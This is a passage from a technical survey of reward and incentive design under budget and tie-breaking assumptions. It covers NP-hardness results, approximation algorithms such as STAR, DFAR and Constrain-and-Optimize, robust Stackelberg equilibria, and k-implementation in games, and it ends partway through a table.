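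This table has one column for each unit of the budget, so it becomes too large when the budget has many digits. Rounding the costs to coarser units keeps the table small but introduces a small error. Ben-Porat and colleagues use this rounding in two special cases that are still NP-hard to solve exactly.

The first case is a stochastic tree, in which each state can be reached from only one other state but the outcome of an action may be random. The knapsack example is such a tree. Randomness makes the problem hard on trees because the designer must divide the budget among branches before knowing which one the agent will reach. In a tree without randomness, every policy leads to a single endpoint, and the designer can compare the endpoints one by one.

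Ben-Porat and colleagues' algorithm for trees, STAR, works backwards from the ends of the tree. For every state and every budget level, it computes the most the designer can get from that state onwards. To do this, it considers each action, the bonus needed to induce it, and the best way to divide the remaining budget among the states that might come next. The bonus is the difference between what the agent would earn from its preferred action and what it would earn from the action the designer wants.

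Ben-Porat and colleagues show that the bonus in one state does not depend on the bonuses offered further down the tree. The cheapest bonuses leave the agent exactly as well off in every state as it would be without any, so they do not change its choices higher up. The designer can therefore compute the bonus for each action in advance, which makes the algorithm much faster than it would be if the bonuses depended on one another.

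STAR measures the budget in units of ε, so it may waste up to ε in each state. If the designer has |S| · ε more to spend, STAR achieves at least the best value possible with the original budget B. Choosing ε = αB/|S| makes the larger budget B(1 + α). The running time is proportional to |A| · |S| · k · (|S|/α)³, where k is the largest number of states that can follow any one state. The algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time but can still be slow. For 100 states, two actions, k = 2 and 10% overspending (α = 0.1), the formula gives about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, and halving α multiplies this by eight.

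The second case is a deterministic problem with a finite horizon, where each action in a given state always leads to the same next state and the agent makes at most H moves. Each policy then corresponds to a single path, but paths can split and rejoin, so there may be exponentially many. This problem is NP-hard because it includes the problem of finding the shortest route through a network subject to a limit on a second quantity, such as total weight. STAR does not work here because a state can have several predecessors, each of which might assign it a different bonus.

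Ben-Porat and colleagues' algorithm for this case, DFAR, describes each path by a pair of numbers, the agent's total reward without bonuses and the designer's total reward. The designer can induce a path with a budget of B exactly when the agent's total is at most B below the most it could get without bonuses. In one of their examples, the agent's favourite path gives the pair (8, 2), and two others give (7, 3.5) and (6, 5). The designer therefore gets 2 with no budget, 3.5 with a budget of 1, and 5 with a budget of 2.

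DFAR also works backwards. In each state, it keeps only the pairs that no other pair beats on both counts. If every reward is a multiple of ε between 0 and 1, the agent's total can take only about H/ε different values, and the algorithm needs to store only the designer's best value for each one. It can therefore find the exact optimum in time proportional to |S| · |A| · (H/ε) · log(|A|H/ε). If the agent can return to earlier states, the algorithm makes a separate copy of each state for every time step, which multiplies the running time by H.

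DFAR first rounds any rewards that are not multiples of ε. With a budget of B + Hε, the value it achieves for the designer is then at most Hε below the best possible with budget B. For example, if H = 5 and ε = 0.01, the designer may spend up to 0.05 more than B and receive up to 0.05 less than that best value. Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random problems with 100,000 paths each, few enough to find the true optimum by checking every path. On average, DFAR did better than its guarantee.

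These guarantees cover only trees and deterministic problems. Rounding also doesn't work for hard incentive problems in general, because finding even an approximate solution is NP-hard when the designer wants to forbid a set of actions as cheaply as possible.

### Ties and near-ties

Ben-Porat and colleagues' budget results depend on the assumption that the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour. In the knapsack example, a bonus of exactly 5 for a task that costs the agent 5 leaves it with 0 whether or not it does the task. The agent would lose nothing by ignoring all the bonuses, and the designer would then get 0 instead of 13. The cheapest bonuses always leave the agent as well off as it would be under its original policy, so an undesired policy may remain optimal even when the designer has found the best possible bonuses.

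If the agent is a perfect optimiser, a tiny additional payment solves this. Zhang and Parkes add a condition to their program requiring the desired action in each state to be better than every alternative by a small amount. When the agent can never return to an earlier state, Ben-Porat and colleagues break ties by adding a small bonus to each desired action and doubling it for each step further from the end. The extra bonus for the right action now is then larger than all the extra bonuses the agent could collect later combined, so the agent never gains by deviating. The total of these extra bonuses can be as small as the designer likes.

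However, a tiny payment does not help if the agent is only approximately optimal. Suppose the agent may choose any policy whose score is less than 0.1 below the best. It reaches each task a third of the time, so neglecting a task must lower its score by at least 0.3 per visit. To guarantee tasks 2 and 3, the designer must offer 5.3 for each, or 10.6 in total, which exceeds the budget of 10. The best the designer can do is guarantee task 1 for 6.3, so the guaranteed value falls from 13 to 9.

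The problem remains NP-hard under this stricter assumption. If all the costs are whole numbers, the designer can add 0.5 to the budget without affording any new combination of tasks. When the agent's possible error is small enough, this 0.5 covers all the extra payments, leaving the original knapsack problem. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on ties being broken in the designer's favour, although such ties affect whether the solution rules out bad behaviour.

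Ben-Porat and colleagues also consider an approximately optimal agent, but theirs gives up a small amount of its own reward only to help the designer. This makes the problem easier, because the designer no longer needs extra budget to match the optimum for trees.

In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) study the opposite case in a simpler setting. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and responds. The leader has m actions and may randomise among them, the follower has n actions, and all payoffs are between 0 and 1. In the standard solution, the follower chooses a best response and breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader can find its best strategy efficiently by solving one linear program for each response it might want to induce.

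Gan and colleagues instead let the follower choose any response whose payoff is less than δ below the best, and they assume that it chooses the one that is worst for the leader. The leader's best strategy under this assumption is called a δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium. It always exists, but finding it is much harder because the leader has to control the whole set of responses that are nearly optimal for the follower. Their algorithm searches through all the possible sets, of which there are up to 2ⁿ if the follower has n actions, so it is practical only when n is small.

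They prove that it is NP-hard to find a strategy within 1/(2n) of the leader's optimum. Unless P = NP, this rules out any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both the size of the game and the desired accuracy, the kind of guarantee STAR provides for trees. For any fixed accuracy, they give a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for fixed accuracy is an open question.

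A leader can still protect itself in many games with little loss of payoff. Suppose that for each of the follower's actions, the leader has a strategy that makes that action better for the follower than all the others by at least Δ. Gan and colleagues call the largest such Δ the inducibility gap. If δ is smaller than Δ, robustness lowers the leader's payoff by at most δ/Δ. For example, let Δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The leader uses its standard strategy with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 it uses the strategy that makes the desired response better by 0.5. The follower now loses at least 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 by choosing anything else, so only the desired response remains. The leader keeps at least 90% of its standard payoff.

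This method is efficient and works like the extra payments in the knapsack example. But it does not always give the best robust strategy, and it fails if δ is larger than Δ. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the leader gets at least 0.25 less than the robust optimum by using either the standard strategy or the most cautious one, which guards against every possible response.

Their hardness result is for games in which the leader randomises over its own actions, so it does not directly apply to bonuses in an MDP. The works discussed here make the following assumptions about the agent:

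| Work | What the designer assumes about the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues; Rakhsha and colleagues | It follows the target, which wins by a fixed margin | Efficient convex program |
| Zhang and Parkes | It breaks ties in the designer's favour, unless the designer adds a margin | NP-hard; exact solver for small problems |
| Ben-Porat and colleagues | It breaks ties in the designer's favour | NP-hard; efficient approximation in two special cases |
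| Banihashem and colleagues | It may choose any near-optimal policy, including the worst for the designer | NP-hard even to approximate when the designer forbids actions at minimum cost |
| Gan and colleagues | It may choose any near-optimal response, including the worst for the leader | NP-hard to find a strategy within 1/(2n) of the optimum |

When there is only one agent, it is reasonable to assume that it breaks ties in the leader's favour, because an indifferent follower loses nothing by doing so, as *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) points out. The argument is less convincing with several followers, because they may settle into different equilibria, and an equilibrium that suits the leader may be worse for some of them. The set of equilibria can also change sharply when the leader's strategy changes slightly, so the paper has the leader plan for approximate equilibria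 as well as exact ones.

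## Forbidding actions at the lowest cost

A designer may have a list of forbidden actions instead of a target policy, like a park manager who accepts any route that keeps visitors off the grass. The designer wants to change the existing rewards as little as possible. Accepting any permitted policy never requires a larger change than targeting one of them, because the designer could always choose that one as the target. But it makes the smallest change much harder to find. For a single target policy, a convex program finds the smallest change or comes within a known distance of it. Banihashem and colleagues proved that when the designer only forbids actions, it is NP-hard to approximate the size of the smallest change even roughly.

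### The theorem

Let R̄ be the original reward function and R the new one. The cost of the change is again the Euclidean distance between them, ‖R − R̄‖. The designer may also want the agent to perform well by the original rewards, so the objective subtracts λ times the agent's original score, where λ ≥ 0 sets how much performance matters. The designer chooses R to minimise

the largest value of ‖R − R̄‖ − λ · ρ(π, R̄) among all policies π that are ε-optimal under R,

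subject to the condition that all these policies are admissible. The objective uses the largest value because Banihashem and colleagues assume pessimistic tie-breaking. They also show that a best R always exists if there is any admissible policy.

The hardness theorem already applies when λ = 0, so that only the cost matters. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems whose lowest cost is at most ξ from problems whose lowest cost is more than

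ξ · √((|S| · |A|)^(1−p)).

With 10,000 state-action pairs, this factor is 10 for p = 0.5 and about 63 for p = 0.1, and it approaches 100 as p approaches 0. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a cost within this factor of the lowest. The theorem holds for every fixed ε above 0 and every fixed γ strictly between 0 and 1, so this limit applies even if the agent is assumed to be very precise or very short-sighted.

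### From covering sets to changing rewards

The proof is a reduction from an NP-hard problem called exact cover by 3-sets. The input is a list of 3k elements and a collection of sets that each contain three of them. The question is whether some k of the sets together contain all the elements, which is possible only if no two of the chosen sets overlap. For example, with six elements (so k = 2) and the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {2,3,4}, the answer is yes because the first two sets contain all six elements.

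Banihashem and colleagues translate such a puzzle into an MDP. The agent first moves at random to one of several states, most of which represent elements. Each element's state has one forbidden action, plus one allowed action for each set that contains the element. Element 2, for instance, has an allowed action for {1,2,3} and another for {2,3,4}. Each allowed action takes the agent to the state for that set, where it collects a prize. All the prizes start at 0.

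The allowed actions already yield a higher return than the forbidden ones, but the margin is too small to stop the forbidden actions from being ε-optimal. If γ = 0.9, the margin is 0.9 too small. A reward of 1 is worth 0.9 to the agent one step earlier, so raising a set's reward to 1 closes the gap for all three of its elements.

The MDP has one extra state, the check state, to stop the designer from raising every prize. Its forbidden action leads to one of the three prizes at random, so each prize of 1 raises that action's value by 0.9/3 = 0.3. The allowed action starts with an advantage 0.6 above the required margin, so the designer can set two prizes to 1 but not all three.

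| Prizes raised to 1 | Elements that still fall short | Spare margin in the check state | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All six | 0.6 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} and {2,3,4} | 5 and 6 | 0 | √2 |
| {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} | None | 0 | √2 |
| All three | None | −0.3 | √3 |

Only the third row meets every requirement. Under these rewards, any policy that takes a forbidden action would gain at least ε by switching to the right allowed action, so it cannot be ε-optimal. The lowest cost is therefore at most √2, or about 1.41. (It is slightly less, because the construction includes a little slack.)

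Raising prizes part of the way does not help. Suppose the designer raises the prizes for {1,2,3} and {2,3,4} by 0.5 each. Elements 2 and 3 belong to both sets, but the agent can take only one action and so collects only one prize, which leaves both elements short by 0.45. In each element's state, at least one allowed action must lead to a prize of nearly 1.

Replacing {4,5,6} with {3,5,6} makes every pair of sets miss some element, so the answer to the puzzle becomes no. The designer could raise all three prizes and repair the check state by raising its allowed reward and lowering its forbidden reward by 0.15 each. This costs about 1.74, not much more than √2. To widen the gap, Banihashem and colleagues make N copies of the check state and of every element's state, but not of the prizes. All the copies of an element lead to the same prizes, so raising a prize still costs the same, but any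 other repair must be repeated in every copy.

The proof shows that when no exact cover exists, the repairs in each copy add at least (γ/8l)²/3 to the sum of squared changes, where l is the number of sets. With γ = 0.9 and l = 3, this is about 0.00047. For a million copies, the total cost is at least √(1,000,000 × 0.00047), or about 22, which is more than 15 times √2. The cost of a "no" instance grows with the square root of N, while the cost of a "yes" instance stays at √k or less. The number of state-action pairs grows in proportion to N, so the ratio between the two costs can come close to √(|S| · |A|), with the constant p accounting for the difference.

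The construction needs many copies to reach the factor in the theorem. For the six-element example with p = 0.5, the formula in the proof gives N ≈ 3.3 billion. The number of copies is still polynomial in the size of the puzzle, as a reduction requires, but the theorem does not show that any particular environment with 10,000 state-action pairs is hard.

### What causes the hardness

Banihashem and colleagues point to the exponential number of admissible policies as a source of the difficulty. In the first example, elements 2, 3 and 4 have two allowed actions each, which gives eight admissible policies. If the designer knew which allowed action to favour in each state, the problem would reduce to forcing a single target policy, so the hard part is choosing that policy.

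However, Banihashem and colleagues show that the problem is easy when the agent's actions don't affect which state it reaches next, because the designer can then settle each state separately. This is true even though there can be just as many admissible policies.

In the reduction, the states share rewards. The reward for {2,3,4} affects three elements and the check state, so whether to use it for element 2 depends on what is best for elements 3 and 4, which depends on the other sets. The hardness comes from combining a choice between allowed actions with rewards that influence the agent's choice in several states at once.

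The hardness does not depend on pessimistic tie-breaking. Suppose ε is 0 and the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour, so the designer only needs some admissible policy to be optimal. The same construction works, because an allowed action must then do at least as well as the forbidden one in every state the agent visits. This gives the same inequalities with a required margin of zero.

The way the designer measures cost matters. Euclidean distance counts each entry in the reward table once, however often the agent collects that reward, so a prize shared by a million copies costs no more than a change to a single copy. Suppose instead that the designer pays bonuses for actions, wants to minimise the expected payment, and can assume that the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour. Ben-Porat and colleagues showed that inducing a policy then costs exactly what the agent gives up by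 following it. The cheapest admissible policy is therefore the one that earns the agent the most from its original rewards, and the designer can find it by deleting the forbidden actions and solving an ordinary planning problem.

### Using a large penalty

A designer who doesn't need the lowest cost can penalise the forbidden actions. In the six-element example, lowering the forbidden action's reward by 0.9 in each element's state meets all the requirements at a cost of 0.9 × √6 ≈ 2.2. With a million copies, the cost rises to about 2,200, while raising two prizes would still cost only 1.41.

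In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) ask how large a penalty has to be if the designer doesn't mind changing the rewards. They study tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. In their simplest example, the agent loses 1 point per step, the goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state is one step away. With a penalty of 1, the agent heads for the unsafe state because it loses less by doing so. A penalty of more than 2 makes the agent go to the goal.

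Their general formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to end the task. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects the agent's chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a deterministic task and falls towards 0 as chance plays a larger part. If ordinary rewards lie between R_min and R_max, a penalty greater than

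(R_max − R_min) · D/C

ensures that every optimal policy makes the probability of reaching an unsafe state as small as possible, whatever the task rewards are. For example, with rewards between −1 and 0, D = 10 and C = 0.5, the penalty must exceed 20.

Calculating D and C exactly would require information about every policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore let the agent estimate the penalty while it learns, from the highest and lowest values it has predicted so far. They also found that the agent takes longer to learn when the penalty is much too large. Their method provides a safe penalty, but it is not designed to stay close to an existing reward function.

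### Paying for one admissible policy

Banihashem and colleagues also propose a simpler substitute for the original problem. The designer chooses one admissible policy and changes the rewards so that it beats every policy that acts differently in any state the chosen policy visits. The original problem requires the best admissible policy to beat only the inadmissible ones.

The difference appears in a single state where two allowed actions each give a reward of 3 and a forbidden action gives 2. If ε = 0.5, the original rewards already suffice, so the cost is 0. The substitute requires one allowed action's reward to exceed the other's by 0.5. The smallest change that achieves this raises one by 0.25 and lowers the other by 0.25, at a cost of about 0.35.

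Any solution to the substitute problem also satisfies the requirements of the original one. Its objective value is worse than the original optimum by at most

(ε/μ_min) · √(|S| · |A|),

where μ_min is the smallest nonzero share of time that any policy spends in any state. In the one-state example, this bound is 0.5 × √3 ≈ 0.87. It can be much larger when some states are rarely visited. With 100 state-action pairs, ε = 0.1 and μ_min = 0.01, it is 100.

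Banihashem and colleagues prove the same inapproximability result for the substitute, using the same construction with rescaled rewards. But the substitute lets the designer split the problem into two parts, searching over policies and using a convex program to estimate the cost of each one.

### When actions do not affect what happens next

The problem has an explicit solution when all actions in a state lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. The agent then only needs to compare the immediate rewards in each state. The share of time it spends in a state, μ(s), is the same under every policy, so the action it is meant to choose must have a reward at least ε/μ(s) higher than the alternatives.

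The designer should favour the allowed action that already has the highest reward in each state. Banihashem and colleagues show that this is never more expensive than favouring another allowed action. The cheapest change for this action uses a threshold x. The designer lowers any rival reward above x to x, leaves the other rivals alone, and sets the favoured action's reward to x + ε/μ(s). The right threshold makes the total reduction equal to the increase:

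Σ max(R̄(s, a) − x, 0) = x + ε/μ(s) − R̄(s, a\*),

where a\* is the favoured action and the sum runs over its rivals.

Suppose the allowed action has a reward of 1, the forbidden action has a reward of 4, and both μ(s) and ε are 0.5. The required margin is 0.5/0.5 = 1. The equation becomes 4 − x = x + 1 − 1, so x = 2. The allowed action's reward is now 3 and the forbidden action's is 2. Each reward has changed by 2, so the cost is √8 ≈ 2.83.

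A second forbidden action with a reward of 1.5 is already below the threshold, so the solution does not change. If its reward is 3, the equation becomes (4 − x) + (3 − x) = x, which gives x = 7/3. The designer lowers both forbidden rewards to about 2.33 and raises the allowed one to about 3.33. The cost increases only slightly, to about 2.94.

This formula solves the substitute problem, so it may also lower the rewards of other allowed actions. A designer who wants the lowest cost in the original problem can leave those rewards unchanged and still treat each state separately.

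### Bounds for general environments

When actions do affect transitions, there is no such formula, but Banihashem and colleagues give two sets of bounds on the lowest achievable value of Φ. Φ is the cost of changing the rewards plus λ times the amount by which the agent's score under the original rewards falls short of the best unrestricted policy's score.

The first set uses Δρ, the amount of original score that the agent must lose if it avoids all forbidden actions:

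(λ + (1 − γ)/2) · Δρ ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + 1/μ_min) · Δρ + (ε/μ_min) · √(|S| · |A|).

The upper bound comes from changing the reward so that the agent adopts the admissible policy with the highest original score. This policy is easy to find, but getting the agent to adopt it can require a large change if the agent gives up a lot in a state it rarely visits. Such a loss hardly affects the average score, but the designer must still change the reward by the full amount of the loss.

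The second set of bounds looks at single actions instead. In each state that a policy visits, one can ask how much the agent would lose by taking the policy's action once and then behaving optimally under the original rewards. Δ_Q is the smallest possible value of the worst such loss among all admissible policies. The bounds are

(λ · μ_min + (1 − γ)/2) · Δ_Q ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + √|S|) · Δ_Q + (ε/μ_min) · √(|S| · |A|).

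The QGreedy algorithm efficiently computes Δ_Q and a policy that achieves it. It finds the state where the best allowed action has the largest loss, and records that loss. It then deletes the state and prunes the remaining states and actions as in the basic problem. It repeats these steps until it has deleted a possible starting state. The round with the smallest recorded loss gives the answer.

These lower and upper bounds can be far apart. For example, if there are 25 states with four actions each, and γ = 0.9, λ = 1, ε = 0.1, μ_min = 0.01, Δρ = 2 and Δ_Q = 3, then Φ is between 2.1 and 302 under the first set of bounds and between 0.18 and 118 under the second. The last term, which accounts for the margins, contributes 100 to each upper bound.

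When λ = 0 and ε is small enough for the margin term to be negligible, the second set also guarantees that the cost of forcing QGreedy's policy is at most about 2√|S|/(1 − γ) times the minimum. This guarantee is weak, but the hardness theorem implies that, for a fixed γ, no efficient algorithm can replace √|S| with a substantially smaller power of |S| in all environments unless P = NP.

### A local search

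Banihashem and colleagues' practical algorithm, Constrain-and-Optimize, looks for a compromise between a policy that performs well and one that is cheap to induce. It starts with the admissible policy that has the highest original score and estimates the cost of forcing it. It then tries to improve on this policy as follows:

1. It ranks the states that the policy visits by how much the agent would lose by taking the policy's action there, since large losses suggest expensive changes.
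2. Starting with the largest loss, it temporarily forbids the policy's action in that state and finds the best policy that remains.
3. It estimates the cost of forcing the new policy. If the objective improves, it adopts the new policy, makes the extra prohibition permanent and returns to the first step. Otherwise, it tries the next state.

The search stops when no state gives an improvement. Each time the algorithm adopts a new policy, it rules out at least one more state-action pair, so it adopts at most |S| · |A| new policies and solves a polynomial number of planning problems and convex programs. The result is never worse than inducing the best admissible policy. But the search may stop at a policy that no single extra prohibition can improve, even though adding several at once would lead to a much better one.

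### Three grid worlds

Banihashem and colleagues tested the algorithm in three small navigation problems with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. After reaching a goal, the agent returns to the start. The table shows the objective, which is the cost minus the agent's original score. Lower values are better, and they can be negative.

| Policy that the designer pays for | Cliff | Action hacking | Grass and mud |
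|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy if nothing were forbidden | 0.27 | −2.04 | −9.54 |
| Best admissible policy | 1.59 | 14.96 | 9.46 |
| QGreedy's policy | 3.93 | 5.00 | 17.26 |
| Constrain-and-Optimize's policy | 1.59 | 3.82 | 7.92 |

The policies in the first row take forbidden actions, so this row only shows what the designer gives up by forbidding them.

In the cliff problem, reaching the goal gives a reward of 20 and every other action gives a reward of −1. The designer forbids moves onto the edge of the cliff. The best admissible policy takes a longer route to the goal, and the local search finds nothing better. QGreedy's policy moves back and forth between the starting state and the one below it and never reaches the goal. Each step back causes only a small loss, because it delays the goal only slightly if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. QGreedy evaluates these losses one at a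 time and does not account for how they add up.

Designers who train AI agents with penalties face a similar problem. *RLVP* (2026) penalises bad actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command. It warns that an agent trained on the penalty alone may learn to do nothing useful, since that avoids every penalty, and it recommends always keeping a reward for completing the task. The term for the original score has this role in Banihashem and colleagues' objective. When λ = 0, the designer has no reason to prefer an agent that reaches the goal to one that wanders harmlessly.

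The action-hacking problem has three kinds of goal, worth 50, 10 and 5. The designer forbids the action that leads to the goal worth 50, because an attacker might exploit it. The best admissible policy leads to a goal worth 10. On the way, the agent has a 20% chance of slipping to a place where it could reach the forbidden goal, so the designer must change the rewards enough to make it give up the 50. Constrain-and-Optimize sends the agent to the goal worth 5 instead. The designer then mainly has to make up the difference between 10 and 5, which lowers the objective from 14.96 to 3.82.

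In the grass-and-mud problem, the agent prefers to walk on grass, which gives a reward of 10 per step, while the designer wants to protect it. Four of the 24 states are grass, and two are goals worth 50 each. The best admissible policy goes around the grass to the goal the agent would have chosen anyway. Constrain-and-Optimize directs the agent to the other goal. This policy earns less under the original rewards but takes smaller changes to the rewards to induce, and the objective falls from 9.46 to 7.92.

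Banihashem and colleagues also varied ε from 0 to 1 and λ from 0 to 10. Constrain-and-Optimize never did worse than the other two admissible methods. Larger values of ε did more harm to the method that selects the best admissible policy, because its selection doesn't account for the cost of forcing that policy. Larger values of λ favoured this method, because they give more weight to the original score.

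These experiments show that the choice of policy can make a large difference even in tiny environments. They are weaker evidence for the algorithm itself because they do not compare it with the true optimum, so it is unclear how far its results are from optimal. The method also needs a separate entry for every state and action. Banihashem and colleagues suggest extending it to agents that use function approximation, such as neural networks, which would be necessary for most practical applications.

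### Related work since 2022

Later papers have relaxed some of these assumptions, though for somewhat different goals. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) consider a designer who has a limited budget of bonuses and wants to lure an agent to certain states. For example, a network defender might place decoys to attract an attacker. They show that the usual solution may fail if the agent breaks ties unfavourably, and that the designer cannot always fix this by making one response uniquely best. The bonuses depend only on the state, so two actions with the same reward and consequences always remain tied.

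Wu and colleagues therefore look for bonuses that achieve the designer's best payoff however the agent breaks ties. Such bonuses exist if the designer could get this payoff under favourable tie-breaking with some of the budget left over. The designer can then spend the rest on a margin, which also protects against small mistakes about the agent's rewards and against an agent that is not fully rational. Their method uses a mixed integer linear program, and in their tests it was more robust than the standard method while requiring a reasonable amount of computation.

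Two other recent papers return to a single desired outcome. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies when an attacker can impose a target policy in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, so the environment can be too large to list state by state. *The Game Changer Problem* (2026) changes a game's payoffs as little as possible to make a chosen outcome its unique equilibrium. It allows only a discrete set of payoffs and finds the exact optimum efficiently with dynamic programming. In Abel and colleagues' setting, however, discrete rewards made it NP-hard to match a list of comparisons between policies, so whether discrete rewards make a design problem harder depends on the designer's goal.

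## Payments that leave several agents no undesired strategy

When several agents act at once, the best choice for each depends on what the others do. A designer can use this by promising one agent a reward for a situation that the others will never bring about. The promise costs nothing, but only if the others' incentives keep them away from that situation. These dependencies make the design problem NP-hard even for two agents who each make a single choice, and even when the only question is whether the designer can succeed without paying anything.

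### Promises that never fall due

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) considers an outsider who can influence a game only by promising payments that depend on what all the players do. The outsider cannot change the rules, forbid any strategy or fine anyone. The outsider knows the players' payoffs and can see what they choose, and the players trust the promises.

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that players avoid dominated strategies. One strategy dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. The players need not reach an equilibrium or guess each other's plans. The promises implement a set of desired outcomes if, with the promised payments included, every combination of undominated strategies leads to an outcome in the set. The cost is the largest total payment the outsider might owe for any of these combinations.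 A k-implementation is one that costs at most k.

In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent that has a provider to itself gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one, and sharing a provider halves these payoffs. The first number in each cell of the table is agent 1's payoff.

| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
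| Agent 1 uses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The outsider wants the agents to use different providers. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one. Depending on what agent 2 does, agent 1 now gets 13 or 6 from the fast provider, compared with 4 or 2 from the slow one. Depending on what agent 1 does, agent 2 gets 4 or 12 from the slow provider, compared with 3 or 6 from the fast one. Agent 1 therefore chooses fast, agent 2 chooses slow, and the outsider owes nothing. Promises of 1 and 4 would have been just enough.

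A strategy profile z consists of one strategy z_i for each player i. Let z_−i stand for the other players' strategies and U_i for player i's payoff. If every player has at least two strategies, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest cost of implementing a single profile z is

k(z) = Σ_i max over x_i of [U_i(x_i, z_−i) − U_i(z_i, z_−i)].

Each term is the most that player i could gain by switching while the others stick to z. The outsider has to cover this gain because it will owe the payment at z. It can promise player i any amount for playing z_i when someone else deviates, because nobody will deviate. In the example, getting both agents to use the fast provider costs 1 + 1 = 2, and getting both to use the slow one costs 4 + 4 = 8.

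If the players believe an outsider's promises of payment, the outsider can bring about an outcome for free exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by switching alone. *K-implementation* uses a single round of promises, while *Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition* studies how to pay players to move to a target equilibrium step by step.

The outcome that the outsider gets for free may be bad for the players. Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011) extend the prisoner's dilemma to show this in *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments*. Two robbery suspects get one year each if both stay silent and three years each if both testify against the other. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other gets four years. If either confesses to the robbery, both get four years. Testifying is each suspect's best strategy. Their boss can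 make them stay silent by promising each a payment worth one year less in prison. The payments cost the equivalent of two years in total and save the suspects four, for a net gain of two.

The police commander can do the opposite for free. The commander promises that a suspect who confesses will serve only two years if the accomplice testifies, and will go free with a share of the loot if the accomplice stays silent. Confessing then dominates the other strategies, so both suspects confess. Neither promise covers that case, so both serve the full four years.

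This assumes that players avoid dominated strategies even when they expect to lose nothing by choosing them. A suspect who is sure that the accomplice will confess gets four years either way and might as well testify. If agents may choose any nearly best response, the designer must make the desired strategy better by some margin in every case, so the commander would have to offer both suspects a small reduction for confessing together. In the service-provider example, promises of 10 already give each agent a margin of at least 1 in every case.

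Players may also randomise. The service-provider game has an equilibrium in which each agent uses the fast provider with probability 0.8 and has an expected payoff of 3.6. These payoffs are more equal than 6 and 4, but worse for both agents. The outsider can implement such an equilibrium for free if it can inspect how the players randomise, as an administrator can when running programs that users submit. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that an outsider who sees only the resulting actions can do the same with a device that helps coordinate the players.

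### Accepting a set of outcomes

A designer who accepts several outcomes may pay much less than one who insists on a particular outcome. Eidenbenz and colleagues give a game in which implementing a set of four profiles costs 2, while implementing any one of them alone costs 11. A smaller game shows how this can happen. The designer accepts any outcome in which player 1 does not play x.

| | Player 2 plays c | Player 2 plays d |
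|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays a | 10, 0 | 1, 10 |
| Player 1 plays b | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |
| Player 1 plays x | 11, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the designer promises player 1 a payment of 1 for the outcome (a, c), then a gives player 1 either 11 or 1 and dominates x, which gives 11 or 0. The designer pays at most 1, but implementing any single one of the four acceptable outcomes costs between 9 and 11, because in each of them one player would gain at least 9 by switching.

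The designer must therefore choose which acceptable strategies should remain undominated. If a player has 20 acceptable strategies, there are over a million possible sets to choose from. It took twelve years to find a correct proof that this problem is hard. In 2004, Monderer and Tennenholtz gave a reduction from SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied. They built a game that was supposed to have an implementation of cost 2 exactly when the formula could be satisfied. Eidenbenz and colleagues found that some games built from unsatisfiable formulas also had an implementation of cost 2, so the reduction did not work. They could not repair it and left the problem's hardness as a conjecture.

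Eidenbenz and colleagues proved hardness for a different measure of cost, the average payment when players choose at random among their undominated strategies. Their reduction is from set cover, the problem of covering all the elements with as few sets as possible. Each element corresponds to an undesired strategy and each set to a desired one. A payment of 1 makes a set's strategy dominate the strategies for the elements in that set, so the lowest average payment corresponds to the smallest cover. The reduction does not work for the worst-case cost, which is 1 however many sets the designer pays for.

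*Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* (Deng, Tang and Zheng, 2016) gives the first correct hardness proof for the worst-case cost, using games with six players. It also proves hardness for two players if a random mixture of strategies can dominate another strategy. For example, a coin toss between a strategy that gives 3 or 0 and one that gives 0 or 3 averages 1.5 whatever the other player does, so it dominates a strategy that always gives 1. Both proofs use a small positive budget.

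Chen, Layegh Khavidaki and colleagues (2023) then proved in *Game Implementation* that the problem is NP-hard for two players with a budget of zero, without using mixtures.

It is less clear whether the problem belongs to NP, but the hardness results hold either way. Deng and colleagues state that it does, because a computer can quickly check a proposed set of promises. The full version of Chen and colleagues' paper, *Game Implementation* (2022), treats membership only as a conjecture.

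### Why two players and no budget are enough

Chen and colleagues reduce from exact cover by 3-sets, the same problem that Banihashem and colleagues used for forbidden actions. In Chen and colleagues' version, every element belongs to exactly three sets, but the earlier six-element example is enough to follow the argument. Its sets are A = {1,2,3}, B = {4,5,6} and C = {2,3,4}, and A and B form the exact cover.

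Both players have the same strategies. Each element is an undesired strategy, and each pairing of an element with a set that contains it is a desired one. For example, "2A" can be read as "A covers element 2". Player 1's payoffs encourage it to match player 2. The table shows three of player 1's strategies against the six strategies of player 2 that involve A or C.

| Player 1 plays | 1A | 2A | 3A | 2C | 3C | 4C |
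|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (undesired) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
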